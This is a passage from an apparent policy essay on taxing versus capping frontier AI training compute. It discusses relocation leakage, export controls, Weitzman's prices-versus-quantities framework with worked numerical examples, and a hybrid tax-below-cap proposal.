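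Irwin and colleagues are right to worry about relocation in the case of training, because a lab can train a model far from its customers and bring the finished files home. If liability depends on where the chips are, the tax that best targets training is therefore the easiest to escape by moving. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax that sellers collect at the point of sale, where moving the data centre makes no difference.

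Leakage also limits how far such a tax can raise a lab's costs. Suppose an untaxed data centre abroad costs 10% more to build and run. Once labs have had time to move, an American tax can't raise their costs by much more than 10%, however high the rate.

How long that takes depends on chips and power. Nvidia can't fill its existing orders, so a lab would struggle to buy a second set of chips for a foreign site, although it could redirect chips it hasn't yet installed. Power is another obstacle. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Kravcenko's *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?* mentions a new 10-megawatt AI facility in Riga. OpenAI would need 190 facilities of that size to replace the capacity it had at the end of 2025.

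But most of the capacity that labs will use in a few years doesn't exist yet. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which is Epoch AI's illustrative reading of the company's forecast, it will have added 84% of that in two years. Builders can choose where to put a new data center much more easily than they can move an existing one. ITIF's claim is therefore too strong for the first year or two of a tax, but more plausible for a tax that lasts a decade.

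The United States could respond by taxing American companies' training runs wherever they take place. Poleg uses Epoch AI's database in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* to show that American and Chinese developers account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Such a tax would therefore cover most of the largest runs outside China, at least for now.

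An American lab can move its computing abroad without moving the company. Kravcenko warns Latvians that a data centre full of American models would bring them little taxable profit, because the intellectual property, customer contracts and billing would stay outside Latvia. For the same reasons, the United States would still have a company to tax. The lab could also try to move its ownership, or investors could back a new lab elsewhere, but either would be a bigger step than renting a foreign data centre.

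Export controls could support the tax. Washington already decides which Nvidia chips Chinese customers may buy, and it could allow large sales to other countries only if they adopted a similar tax or reported how buyers used the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide register of chips and checks on their location after sale. They want these tools to enforce a pause in large training runs, but tax inspectors could use them too. They acknowledge that some of their proposals are not ready, particularly those that require changes to the chips.

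### Setting a price or setting a limit

A tax sets a price and lets companies decide how much to train, while a cap sets the amount and leaves the value of extra compute uncertain. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that either can achieve the same result if the government knows what an activity is worth to companies and how much harm it does, so the choice between them matters when the government has to guess at these values.

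Suppose the government expects the largest run to use 200 units of compute without a tax, and 20 fewer for every $1 million of tax per unit. It wants a run of 100 units, so it can set either a tax of $5 million per unit or a cap of 100 units. But the lab is equally likely to want 40 units more or 40 units fewer than the government expects at every tax rate.

| | Lab wants less than expected | Lab wants more than expected |
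|---|---|---|
| Size of the run with the tax | 60 units | 140 units |
| Size of the run with the cap | 100 units | 100 units |
| Value of one more unit under the cap, beyond its cost | $3 million | $7 million |

If each unit of compute does $5 million of harm to outsiders, the tax is ideal because the lab uses a unit only when it is worth more than the harm. The cap is off by 40 units in either direction and wastes $40 million. But if the harm from each extra unit rises steeply beyond 100 units, the cap is better because it prevents the 140-unit run.

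Weitzman's formula puts a number on this. With his symbols changed to suit training runs:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about the value of an extra unit, c is how fast that value falls as the run grows, and h is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. In the example, σ is $2 million and c is $0.05 million per unit. The tax is better by $40 million if h is zero, but the cap is better by $120 million if h is $0.2 million per unit.

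Calero draws a similar distinction, preferring caps for catastrophic risks, which may appear suddenly, and taxes for unemployment, which should rise more smoothly with AI use. The argument for caps is weaker if nobody knows where the danger begins. If a catastrophe is equally likely to start at any size between 50 and 500 units, each extra unit in that range adds the same expected harm. This makes h zero in Weitzman's formula, which favours a tax, though an enormous catastrophe would require an enormous tax.

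Two other results in Weitzman's paper favour a cap. First, when each extra unit does more harm than the last, uncertainty about how strongly companies respond to price strengthens the case for a limit, and nobody has measured that response for frontier labs. Second, taxes have an advantage when many independent companies face different costs, because those that can cut back cheaply will cut back most. That advantage is smaller for frontier labs, because there are only a few of them and they use similar technology.

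Weitzman notes that the choice wouldn't matter if the government could adjust its rules continually and companies responded at once. The government could then raise a tax that proved too low. But by the time officials learn that a tax was too low to prevent a training run, the lab may already have the model.

### Who keeps the value of scarce compute

A cap makes permission to train valuable, even if the government doesn't charge for it. If demand in the example turns out as expected, a lab at the 100-unit cap would pay up to $5 million for permission to use one more unit. The government could collect that value with a tax, or by auctioning 100 permits if enough labs compete for them. It could also let the labs keep it.

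| Rule | Compute used | Government receives | Labs lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $5 million a unit | 100 units | $500 million | $750 million |
| Auction of 100 permits | 100 units | $500 million | $750 million |
| Cap without a charge | 100 units | $0 | $250 million |

The labs lose $250 million in every case because they give up 100 units that were worth more than they cost. The other $500 million is only a transfer. A free cap can therefore restrain training as much as a tax at a third of the cost to the labs, which may make it easier for them to accept.

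If the government limits something earlier in the supply chain, a different company gains from the scarcity. Al Ramiah and colleagues include quotas on chip production among their tools. With fewer chips for sale, chipmakers could charge more for each one, and part of the scarcity value would go to Nvidia. Under a ban on new data centres, part of it would go to the owners of existing ones.

Tradable permits can let the largest run grow even when total compute is capped. Suppose five labs each have permits for 100 units. If one buys another's permits and trains with 200, total compute is unchanged but the largest run has doubled. Calero is sceptical of cap-and-trade for a related reason. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but an operation in a frontier lab's research isn't interchangeable with one at a start-up. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*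 finds more generally that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the things a government regulates are not perfect substitutes. A government could still auction permits if it also set a maximum for any single run.

### A tax below a cap

Calero combines the two approaches. Each AI company would face a hard cap on its research compute for the year, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. Small companies would owe nothing. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely.

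The example shows why the tax and the cap work well together. Suppose the government charges $4 million a unit and caps the run at 100 units. If the lab wants less compute than expected, the tax holds the run to 80 units and the cap isn't needed. If the lab wants more, it would use 160 units under the tax alone, but the cap limits it to 100. The tax then doesn't reduce training any further, but it transfers $400 million of the scarcity value to the government.

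A cap enforced by the government also addresses the worry about pass-through, because a lab cannot exceed it no matter how much money it recovers from customers.

Climate economists have studied the reverse combination, a limit that companies can exceed by paying a set price. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) found that a strict emissions target with a high "trigger price" does much better than permits alone. The option to pay protects the economy if cutting emissions turns out to be very expensive. That makes sense for harm that builds up gradually, but if the fear is a single dangerous model, it would let the most determined lab buy its way past the limit.

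Calero's separate limit on training runs is essential because an annual cap alone would let a lab put all its research compute into one run. If the final run normally takes a tenth of that compute, the lab could make it ten times as large without exceeding the cap. The annual cap slows the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The plan is weakest where companies learn from one another. Calero accepts that published research and ideas passing between labs could keep improving algorithms even if every company obeyed its cap. If so, the government might need a cap for the whole field. Caps on individual companies would also hold back the leaders while others caught up, which Calero considers worse for some risks. A company with a fifth of the leader's research compute, growing fivefold a year, would reach the same cap in 12 months.
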